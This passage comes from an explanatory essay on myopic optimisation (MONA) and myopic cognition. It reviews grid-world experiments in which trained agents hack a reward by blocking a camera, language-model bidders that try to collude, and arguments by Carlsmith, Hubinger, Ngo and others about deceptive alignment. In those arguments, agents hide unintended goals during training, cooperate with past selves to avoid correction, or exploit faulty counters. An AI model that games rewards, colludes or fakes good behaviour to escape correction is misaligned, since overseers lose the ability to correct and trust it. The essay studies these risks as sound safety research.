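Two-step episodes allow only two horizons, one step or two, but Camera Dropbox episodes last up to 50 moves, so Farquhar and colleagues could vary the horizon gradually. The standard version is a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The agent gets a reward of 1 per box and a penalty of 0.01 per move, so pushing in a second box increases its total reward even if that takes 99 extra moves, which is more than an episode allows. The designers' true objective gives 1 for the first box and −1 for the second, so an agent that pushes in both gets a total of 0 for the boxes and has wasted its moves.

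In the main version of this experiment, the researchers used value iteration instead of having the agent learn by trial and error. Value iteration calculates the value of every state by working backwards from the rewards. Each round of calculation takes in one more reward, so the number of rounds sets the optimisation horizon. The researchers tried every horizon from a single step to the full episode.

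They calculated the best policy under the true objective and used its expected return from each state as the approval, to represent a perfect supervisor. They simulated worse supervisors by adding random noise to the approval.

When approval was perfect, the agent with a one-step horizon pushed a single box into the hole, as intended. As the horizon grew, more starting positions led to hacking. With noisier approval, agents with short horizons often failed to finish the task and needed a longer horizon to perform well. But even with a lot of noise, the researchers could find a horizon at which the agent usually did the task without hacking.

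The failures probably happen because a useful move is worth little more than a wasted one. Being one move closer to the finish is worth only 0.01, a difference easily hidden by noise with a standard deviation of 0.9. An agent that looks further ahead can rely on the much larger reward for getting a box into the hole.

Farquhar and colleagues also removed the approval completely. The agent then needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it hacked less than an agent with very noisy approval. They conclude that the short horizon prevents hacking and that approval makes the agent competent. The comparison suggests that a very unreliable supervisor can be worse for safety than none, perhaps because random errors sometimes give high scores to the moves that begin a hack.

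The longest safe horizon depends on the length of the hack. In a modified version with four semi-transparent boxes, the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be without leading to hacking. Making the grid larger had no such benefit, because it lengthened the intended task as well as the hack. A long hack therefore allows a longer horizon only if the intended task is shorter than the hack. The researchers note that designers of real systems won't know how long the hack is and will have to use a cautious estimate.

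A repeat of the basic comparison used a neural network trained with PPO. On average over ten runs, ordinary PPO learned to block the camera, while MONA learned the intended behaviour. Ordinary training doesn't always find the hack; it did in two of three earlier runs.

A further experiment tested whether MONA agents don't hack because they never try the hack or because training doesn't reinforce it when they do. The researchers started MONA training with a policy that always hacked, so the agent had plenty of experience of the hack and its high return. In all three runs, it unlearned the hack and learned the intended behaviour, in about as many steps as learning that behaviour from scratch would have taken. This is strong evidence that MONA changes what training reinforces. The approval was perfect, however, so the agent got an accurate low score each time it began to block the camera.

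### Approval that has to be learned

Outside a grid world, a supervisor would have to learn what to approve of. Heath (2026), an independent researcher, made a first attempt to test this in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* by adapting the public code and replacing the perfect approval with learned estimates.

| Training | Hacked | Did the intended task | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 91.5% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
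| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% | about 88% |

The first two rows come from PPO results that the MONA researchers released. Heath read the numbers from their files and didn't repeat the training, so these rows give exact figures for the original result but don't independently confirm it. Heath did rerun the value-iteration version.

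The learned approval came from two simple statistical models that had studied example episodes. One estimated the probability that an action belonged to an episode with the intended behaviour, and the other the probability that it belonged to an episode with hacking. The approval was the difference:

approval = P(intended) − P(hacked)

To train the second model, someone has to label examples of the hack. The main claim for MONA is that it works when the supervisor can't recognise a hack, so this version tests an easier case. The labels also depend on how the example episodes turned out, so some information about outcomes gets back into the approval.

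The 0.0% in the last row is hard to interpret because the agent had learned so little, and, as Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. It trained for 1,536 moves, or about thirty full-length episodes, compared with about a million moves in the original PPO runs. Its average return under the true objective was −0.363. An agent that moves around for 50 steps without scoring gets −0.5, so most episodes probably ended with no box in the hole.

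The learned approval may have prevented hacking, or it may have been too poor to teach the agent any consistent behaviour. Training an ordinary RL agent for the same number of moves would be a useful check. If that agent didn't hack either, the absence of hacking under MONA would be very weak evidence that the learned approval prevented it.

Heath tried training lengths of 768, 1,536 and 3,072 moves and ran most configurations only once, so nobody knows how much the results vary by chance. Longer training might make the agent competent, bring the hacking back, or both. Heath also discloses that AI coding agents wrote some of the code and ran some of the experiments, and suggests that someone else rerun them. The pilot still shows that perfect approval contributed greatly to the original result, since no configuration with learned approval came close to the 99.9%.

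### A longer test with language models

Farquhar and colleagues also tried to test MONA with language models in longer episodes. In their Auction environment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Each agent had a limit price for every auction, and the winner earned the difference between its limit and the price it paid. Each agent had the higher limit in exactly half of the auctions.

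The agents could therefore gain by colluding. If their limits are 10 and 8 and both bid as high as they can, the first agent wins at about 8 and earns 2. If the second agent doesn't bid, the first can buy for almost nothing and earn nearly 10. The agents can swap roles in the next auction, so both end up much better off.

With MONA, each auction was a separate step. An agent that stands aside earns nothing in that auction, and it gets no credit in training for the favour it receives in the next one. As the researchers expected, MONA agents bid up to their limits. The researchers expected ordinary RL agents to learn to collude.

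The ordinary agents tried to collude. Some told each other their limits openly, and others gave hints in their messages or signalled through their opening bids. Their rewards rose sharply when this worked, but the collusion never lasted, and they ended up bidding to their limits as the MONA agents did. Farquhar and colleagues think the most likely cause was the training set-up, in which two agents were learning at once over much longer episodes than in the other experiments.

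They reported the result as inconclusive and left it out of their main comparison. An experiment can show that MONA prevents a hack only if ordinary RL learns the hack under the same conditions. With language models, they got ordinary RL to learn the hack only in two-step episodes.

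## Does myopic training produce an agent that thinks myopically?

The MONA experiments measured only how agents behaved on tasks like the ones they trained on. Agents with different aims can behave identically throughout training, so the results don't show what these agents were aiming at.

Suppose a careful supervisor trains two repair agents with γ = 0, giving an approval of 1 for delivering and 0.9 for setting up. The "approval agent" learns to choose whatever the supervisor will rate highest. The "counter agent" learns to seek the highest number on the job counter for the least effort. Until it finds out that the counter is faulty, delivering is the best way it knows to raise the number, so both agents deliver and get perfect scores. The counter agent then reads about the fault in a maintenance manual, which gives it a reason to set up twice and trigger. If training is still going on,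 the algorithm discourages setting up in A because it scores 0.9 instead of 1, but if training has ended, the algorithm no longer corrects the agent.

The counter agent follows a three-step plan, although each training update covered only one step. A short horizon limits which consequences training rewards, but the trained agent may still care about later ones, and an agent with long-term aims can pursue a plan of any length. Much of the safety argument therefore depends on whether myopic training also produces myopic cognition, meaning that the agent doesn't choose actions for their long-term consequences.

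### Planning for an immediate score

Ngo sees little reason to expect myopic training to produce an agent that thinks myopically, because planning ahead also helps a myopic agent that learns from optimal Q-values. The agent in the repair example can memorise six numbers, but an agent playing Go or working on a long software project keeps meeting states it has never seen. A good way to estimate an action's Q-value in those states is to work out where the action leads. Training reinforces whatever thinking gives accurate estimates, so it reinforces looking ahead.

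An agent can get good estimates without looking ahead. One commenter on a related argument pointed out that training strengthens whatever behaviour led to high scores in the past, which may leave an agent with many habits and no explicit forecasts. For example, the network that suggests moves in AlphaGo doesn't plan, although AlphaGo as a whole does. Another commenter replied that planners would do better in training, because they can respond to a change as soon as they foresee its effects, whereas an agent that relies on habit has to suffer the losses first.

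Shah agrees with Ngo here. He thinks myopic training isn't particularly likely to give a generally intelligent system myopic cognition, and he never counted myopic cognition as a major benefit of the training. His own argument, about small errors in approval, could hold even if the agent plans far ahead.

But an agent can plan far ahead without having long-term goals. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, a 2021 proposal for how a myopic agent might make decisions, led to a discussion of this distinction. To imitate a far-sighted person, a model has to work out what that person would do to reach distant goals. The model's own objective may still be only to predict the person's next action correctly. If so, it has no reason to choose an answer now that would make the person easier to predict later. Ngo's argument therefore shows that myopic training can reward the ability to plan far ahead, but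 not that the agent will adopt long-term goals.

We may not be able to tell from an agent's scores which aims it has adopted. Suppose an agent adds one feature to a program in each episode, and a programmer scores the feature by guessing how many new users it will attract. An agent that learns to simulate the feature's release and count the users will find features that score well, so training reinforces this way of thinking. The agent might be aiming for a high guess or for many new users, and both aims lead to the same features as long as the guesses are accurate.

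A participant in the debate about Ngo's critique asked Hubinger why training would select a model that works out how a person would pursue a goal and then copies the person, over a model that simply pursues the goal. Hubinger had argued that the two can behave differently. A model that imitates another agent will copy its odd habits, while a model that pursues the same reward directly will not. Training on imitation can therefore favour the imitator, but only to the extent that such habits appear in the training examples.

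### Why Hubinger wants myopic cognition

Hubinger hopes that myopic cognition will prevent deceptive alignment, in which an agent has unintended goals and behaves well during training only so that training doesn't change them. An agent that puts no weight on later results has no direct reason to do this.

Ngo cares much more about how the agent thinks than about how developers train it, and he finds it quite plausible that non-myopic training could produce a myopic agent. He also expects that, whatever kind of thinking turns out to be desirable, non-myopic training could develop it at least as well as myopic training. On both views, the training horizon and the agent's way of thinking are largely separate.

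Hubinger makes an exception for imitative amplification, which he thinks needs myopic training. If a person rates the model's answers instead, the method loses its guarantee that the model will approach the behaviour it is supposed to imitate.

Training could also make a myopic agent far-sighted by rewarding deception. Suppose the stamp collector, which gets its reward each evening, has come to want only blue stamps. It passes up good opportunities to collect other colours, which lowers its score. Training could fix this by correcting the goal, or by making the agent care about future blue stamps too. In the second case, the agent would collect every colour during training to stop its goal from being changed, then go back to blue stamps afterwards. Hubinger argues that the second change might be easier to make, since the right goal may be complicated, while the existing goal only needs a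 longer time limit.

*Scheming AIs*, a 2023 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, examines whether AI systems might fake good behaviour in training to gain power. Carlsmith doubts that training could easily turn a myopic agent into one with long-term goals. Gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, makes many tiny adjustments, each in a direction that improves the score. An agent that cares about the next two days instead of one may gain nothing from deception, so a slightly longer horizon may not improve its score. Carlsmith compares the agent to a person who mainly wants to spend time with his family. No tiny change in the strength of his brain's connections seems likely to make him care most about the distant future. But Carlsmith doesn't rule the change out, because large networks often have paths to improvement that nobody anticipated.

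### Goals that reach beyond the episode

Long-term goals could also arise without any benefit from deception. Carlsmith defines an episode as the period after an action during which its consequences can affect the training updates. If training runs from January to July, no episode can be longer than six months. If a supervisor scores each action before seeing its results, the episode lasts only one step. He then asks why an agent might care about anything beyond the episode.

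Myopic training may not produce a myopic agent, partly because goals don't usually come with a time limit. Developers who reward an agent for collecting gold coins within ten minutes may end up with an agent that wants gold coins for all time. An agent with either goal can earn the same reward, and the unlimited goal may be simpler because it doesn't include a stopping time. Carlsmith compares this to evolution, which has never selected anyone for effects a trillion years away but has still produced some people who care about them.

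This problem may be smaller for approval than for coins. Carlsmith notes that a goal can stay within the episode without mentioning time. For example, a model might care that its answer is honest but not care what the answer causes. "Choose the action that my supervisor would approve of now" has the same form. An agent that learned this goal would have nothing to extend into the future, but one that learned "get as much approval as possible" would.

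Carlsmith also points out that an agent may not measure time as people do. It might learn to finish a task within a hundred clicks, which could take a minute in a simulator but a week if it has to wait for a human to answer. A limit in clicks may therefore not confine its goals to a fixed period of calendar time. He also considers agents that start with a mix of habits and impulses, reflect on what they really want, and settle on something long-term. Some people have done this through moral philosophy. He gives this comparison limited weight because many people never reflect in this way, and those who do often still choose short-term goals.

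Language models may also pick up long-term goals from training text written by and about people who have them. A model may start imitating such a character while doing a task that rewards only the next step. A trade can also lead a myopic agent to act for the future. For example, someone might offer the stamp collector more stamps today in exchange for a guaranteed payment tomorrow. Outer selection loops, such as keeping the agents that did best over several episodes, can also favour far-sighted behaviour.

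Developers may want short episodes to produce long-term goals. Carlsmith gives the example of a company that wants a model to maximise next year's profit. Waiting a year for each reward would take too long, so the company rewards actions that look likely to increase profit later. This closely resembles myopic training with far-sighted approval. The model might learn to please whoever assesses it. But if the assessor is accurate and hard to fool, a model that aims for profit may do at least as well, because it doesn't have to think about the assessor.

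This is awkward for defenders of myopic training, who need far-sighted approval to make their agents competitive. The more accurate the supervisor's forecasts are, the better a long-term goal fits the scores. Even with a short training horizon, that goal can concern events years away, because the forecasts can too. Carlsmith adds that forecasts are a poor way to choose between similar goals. A supervisor may expect a strategy to make the company successful in three years without being able to tell whether it will also do a lot of harm to others. Scores based on the actual results could reflect that harm.

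Developers also don't always want an agent that ignores the future. Carlsmith notes that a company training a chatbot on short conversations still wants it to refuse to help build a bomb that will go off in ten years. A supervisor can teach this by approving refusals, but the agent might learn either to refuse such requests or to care about preventing the explosion.

### How training discourages long-term goals

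The main argument that myopic training does produce a myopic agent is that consequences beyond the episode have no direct effect on training. An agent can ignore them without losing any reward. Training also penalises an agent that gives up reward within the episode for something later. Carlsmith imagines a model that has five minutes to solve a maths problem. It spends them writing a letter asking the world to solve the problem within the next century, because it thinks this gives the best chance of an eventual solution. The model gets no reward, and training makes such letters less likely.

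Even a long-term goal that leads to good behaviour may reduce an agent's reward, because the agent wastes effort thinking about results that don't count towards it. Whether training removes the goal depends on how small a loss of reward it can correct. In the repair example, the counter agent loses no reward until it learns about the fault, so until then training does not push it to change.

Developers can strengthen the pressure toward myopia, for example by offering an agent more coins later in exchange for fewer coins now and penalising it if it accepts. Carlsmith expects such tests to work best before the agent has situational awareness, meaning that it understands what it is and that it is in training. Once it does, an agent that wants coins for all time may decline the offer to keep training from changing its goal.

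Episode length probably matters too. Carlsmith's intuition is that longer episodes make goals beyond the episode more likely, though he can only partly justify it. An agent trained on month-long tasks will be more used to thinking about long-term effects and better at predicting them, so it already has much of what a far-sighted schemer needs. This somewhat supports using short horizons, but it gives less support to myopic training with far-sighted approval, which may teach an agent the same habits.

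If training did produce an agent that wants only immediate reward, it could still help with long-term goals. Carlsmith imagines asking such a system how to make a billion dollars legally within a year. If the user can recognise good next steps, the system gets the most reward by suggesting steps that lead to that goal. If the user is easy to fool, the system will suggest plans that look good but don't work. Carlsmith considers this failure less dangerous than a system that uses the plans to gain power for itself. But he acknowledges that developers may not be able to control which goals their systems end up with, and that someone could fairly easily turn a short-sighted system into a long-term planner.

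### Cooperating with later selves

Even an agent that cares only about the present might act for the future if it believes its choices are linked to those of its other selves. In Xu and Hubinger's button example, an agent doesn't press the button because it expects its predecessor to have made the same choice.

In deceptive alignment, the benefit from earlier selves could be the agent's own existence. Suppose an agent is in use today only because earlier versions hid their goals. If it thinks that all versions decide alike, it may hide its own goals too, even though it doesn't care what happens to later versions. The earliest version has no earlier versions to benefit from, but it might also hide its goals if it can't be sure that it is the earliest.

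Myopic training works against this kind of cooperation. Pressing the button earns 1 more in the current episode than refraining, so training reinforces pressing, whatever the agent believes about its predecessors. But this pressure ends when training ends. Training also fails to discourage cooperation that earns a higher immediate score, as when a deceptive agent behaves well in training.

Uncertainty can have a similar effect. Xu and Hubinger consider two selfish players who each choose to cooperate or defect, with a 50% chance that their actions get swapped before the game pays out:

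| Your choice and the other player's | Your usual payoff | Your average payoff with swapping |
|---|---|---|
| cooperate, cooperate | 1 | 1 |
| cooperate, defect | −1 | 0.5 |
| defect, cooperate | 2 | 0.5 |
| defect, defect | −1 | −1 |

Defecting brings at least as much reward as cooperating when there is no swapping, but cooperating always brings more once swapping is added, because each player may turn out to be the victim of their own defection. Similarly, an agent that cares only about the present moment but doesn't know whether it is in training or in use might behave well in case it is in training.

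In a third example, an agent can stop the environment for a reward of +1, or take −1 to give the previous episode's agent +10. Stopping looks better because the agent already exists, but it might be a simulation that its predecessor is running to decide whether to let it exist. In that case, taking the −1 improves its chances of existing. An agent that reasons this way may keep serving the aims of its past versions after release.

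Xu and Hubinger suggest that these agents are too clever, and that safety may require a deliberately "dumb" decision theory. An agent using it would always defect against copies of itself, never doubt where or when it is, and never accept deals of this kind or turn itself into an agent that would. Causal decision theory (CDT), under which an agent considers only what its action will cause, meets most of these conditions. But a CDT agent may foresee that it would do better with another decision theory and switch to it.

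### LCDT and its problems

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* tries to repair causal decision theory (CDT). A CDT agent uses a diagram of causes and effects to find the action with the best results. A "lonely" CDT (LCDT) agent uses the same kind of diagram, but before deciding, it cuts the last link in every path from its decision to another agent's decision. It treats its own later decisions the same way and fills the gaps with fixed expectations. It therefore chooses as if its actions could not affect anyone's decisions, including its own later ones. It can still learn how people respond to it, because the cuts apply only when it makes a decision.

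A test case shows why this might prevent deception. An agent passes first through training and then, if it has behaved well, into use, but it can't tell which stage it is in. Misbehaving in training earns 1 and ends the run, while misbehaving in use earns 4. Good behaviour earns nothing itself. An agent that misbehaves with probability p at each stage earns on average

p + 4p(1 − p)

which is highest at p = 5/8, where it is about 1.56. Always misbehaving earns only 1, so an agent that plans ahead has a reason to behave well some of the time. An LCDT agent thinks that nothing it does in training can affect the overseer, so only the stage of use matters to it, and there misbehaving is best. It therefore always misbehaves, and its developers find out during training. The aim of LCDT is to make bad aims visible early, so that developers can correct them. It doesn't make the agent's aims good.

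LCDT greatly limits what an agent can do. An LCDT agent wouldn't ask a person to open a door, because it would expect the request to make no difference. If its score depends on a human's approval, it is indifferent between all its actions, so LCDT doesn't suit an agent meant to choose actions by the approval they will get. LCDT's designers hope to use it mainly to simulate people or other systems, which doesn't require the agent to influence anyone.

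An LCDT agent also has to identify which parts of its diagram are agents. If it models a person as a collection of nerve cells, with no single part that counts as an agent, it cuts no links and may manipulate the person freely. Defenders reply that LCDT at least reduces the problem of defining myopia to that of defining an agent.

Some long plans don't depend on influencing agents. An LCDT agent might start building a factory, for example, if it expects its later selves to continue the work. Suppose the repair agent assumes that, whatever it does now, its later selves will set up and trigger with probability q and otherwise deliver. As with the supervisor's forecasts, setting up in A is then worth more than delivering if q is above about 1.1%. LCDT removes the agent's reason to influence its later choices, but the agent can still plan to exploit the faulty counter because the counter isn't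 an agent. The hack stays attractive unless the agent's fixed expectations happen to exclude it. If the agent assumed that it would never act again, it would avoid the hack but could hardly carry out any useful task of several steps.

Much of the discussion of LCDT concerned an agent that burns someone's kite but must still expect that person to fly it as often as before. One critic called this incoherent, since the agent could be 99% sure that the kite is gone and 80% sure that its owner is flying it. Hubinger accepted this because the agent uses the distorted model only to make decisions, not to learn. The critic replied that the agent might delete itself to free up disk space, or do people great harm for a tiny gain elsewhere. Hubinger answered that it would do these things in training too, where developers could see and correct them.

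Hubinger found another objection more serious. To simulate people well, an LCDT agent may have to build simulations that contain agents. It would then believe that it can't affect the results through those agents, so it would misjudge how to improve its simulation. Hubinger thought it might avoid the problem by simulating people without creating agents inside itself, but he conceded that there might be no efficient way to do this.

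### Planning inside language models

Researchers can look for signs of planning in language models, which produce text one token at a time. Training scores a model on its prediction of each next token. But in a transformer, the usual type of language model, the computation at one token feeds into the predictions of later ones, so training can also shape it to help with those. Carlsmith therefore warns against treating each token as a separate episode.

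*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) tested how much this matters. It distinguishes two explanations for why a model's internal state might contain information about later tokens. In "pre-caching", the model computes something that is useless for the next token but will help later. With "breadcrumbs", what helps with the next token also happens to help with later ones. To separate them, the researchers trained some models myopically, so that training didn't adjust earlier computations to reduce errors on later tokens. The resulting loss of performance, called the myopia gap, measures how much ordinary models rely on pre-caching.

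Transformers learned to pre-cache in an artificial task that required it. On ordinary text, small models such as GPT-2 (2019) did very little pre-caching. Larger models did more, and the researchers describe them as planning for the future in a way that small ones can't. Even these larger models were small by 2026 standards, so the upward trend is more informative than the size of the effect.

*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that how much a model plans depends on the task. The researchers compressed a model's internal computations into a limited set of codes, then measured how much the codes from before the first output token revealed about the computations behind later tokens. When the model generated text from a formal grammar, these early codes were informative mainly about the next few tokens. In a long path-finding task, where choosing the first step well requires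 knowing the rest of the route, they were also informative about much later tokens. This was true of models trained to predict one token at a time and of models trained to predict several at once.

These results support Ngo's point about cognition, since training on an immediate score can produce a model that works out later steps when doing so helps with the present one. They are much weaker evidence about goals. Ordinary text prediction trains on fixed documents, so a model can't improve its score by steering the text towards something easier to predict. If a model works out the end of a route before naming the first turn, its only goal may still be to name that turn correctly.

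The planning in these studies also took place within a single piece of text. Under MONA, a whole turn of dialogue or a long block of code can be one action, so a model could plan all of it without looking past its one-step horizon. An agent that does look further may do so only to predict its supervisor's score. The approval agent and the counter agent could make the same forecast of what setting up leads to, so finding that forecast inside a network wouldn't show which agent it was.
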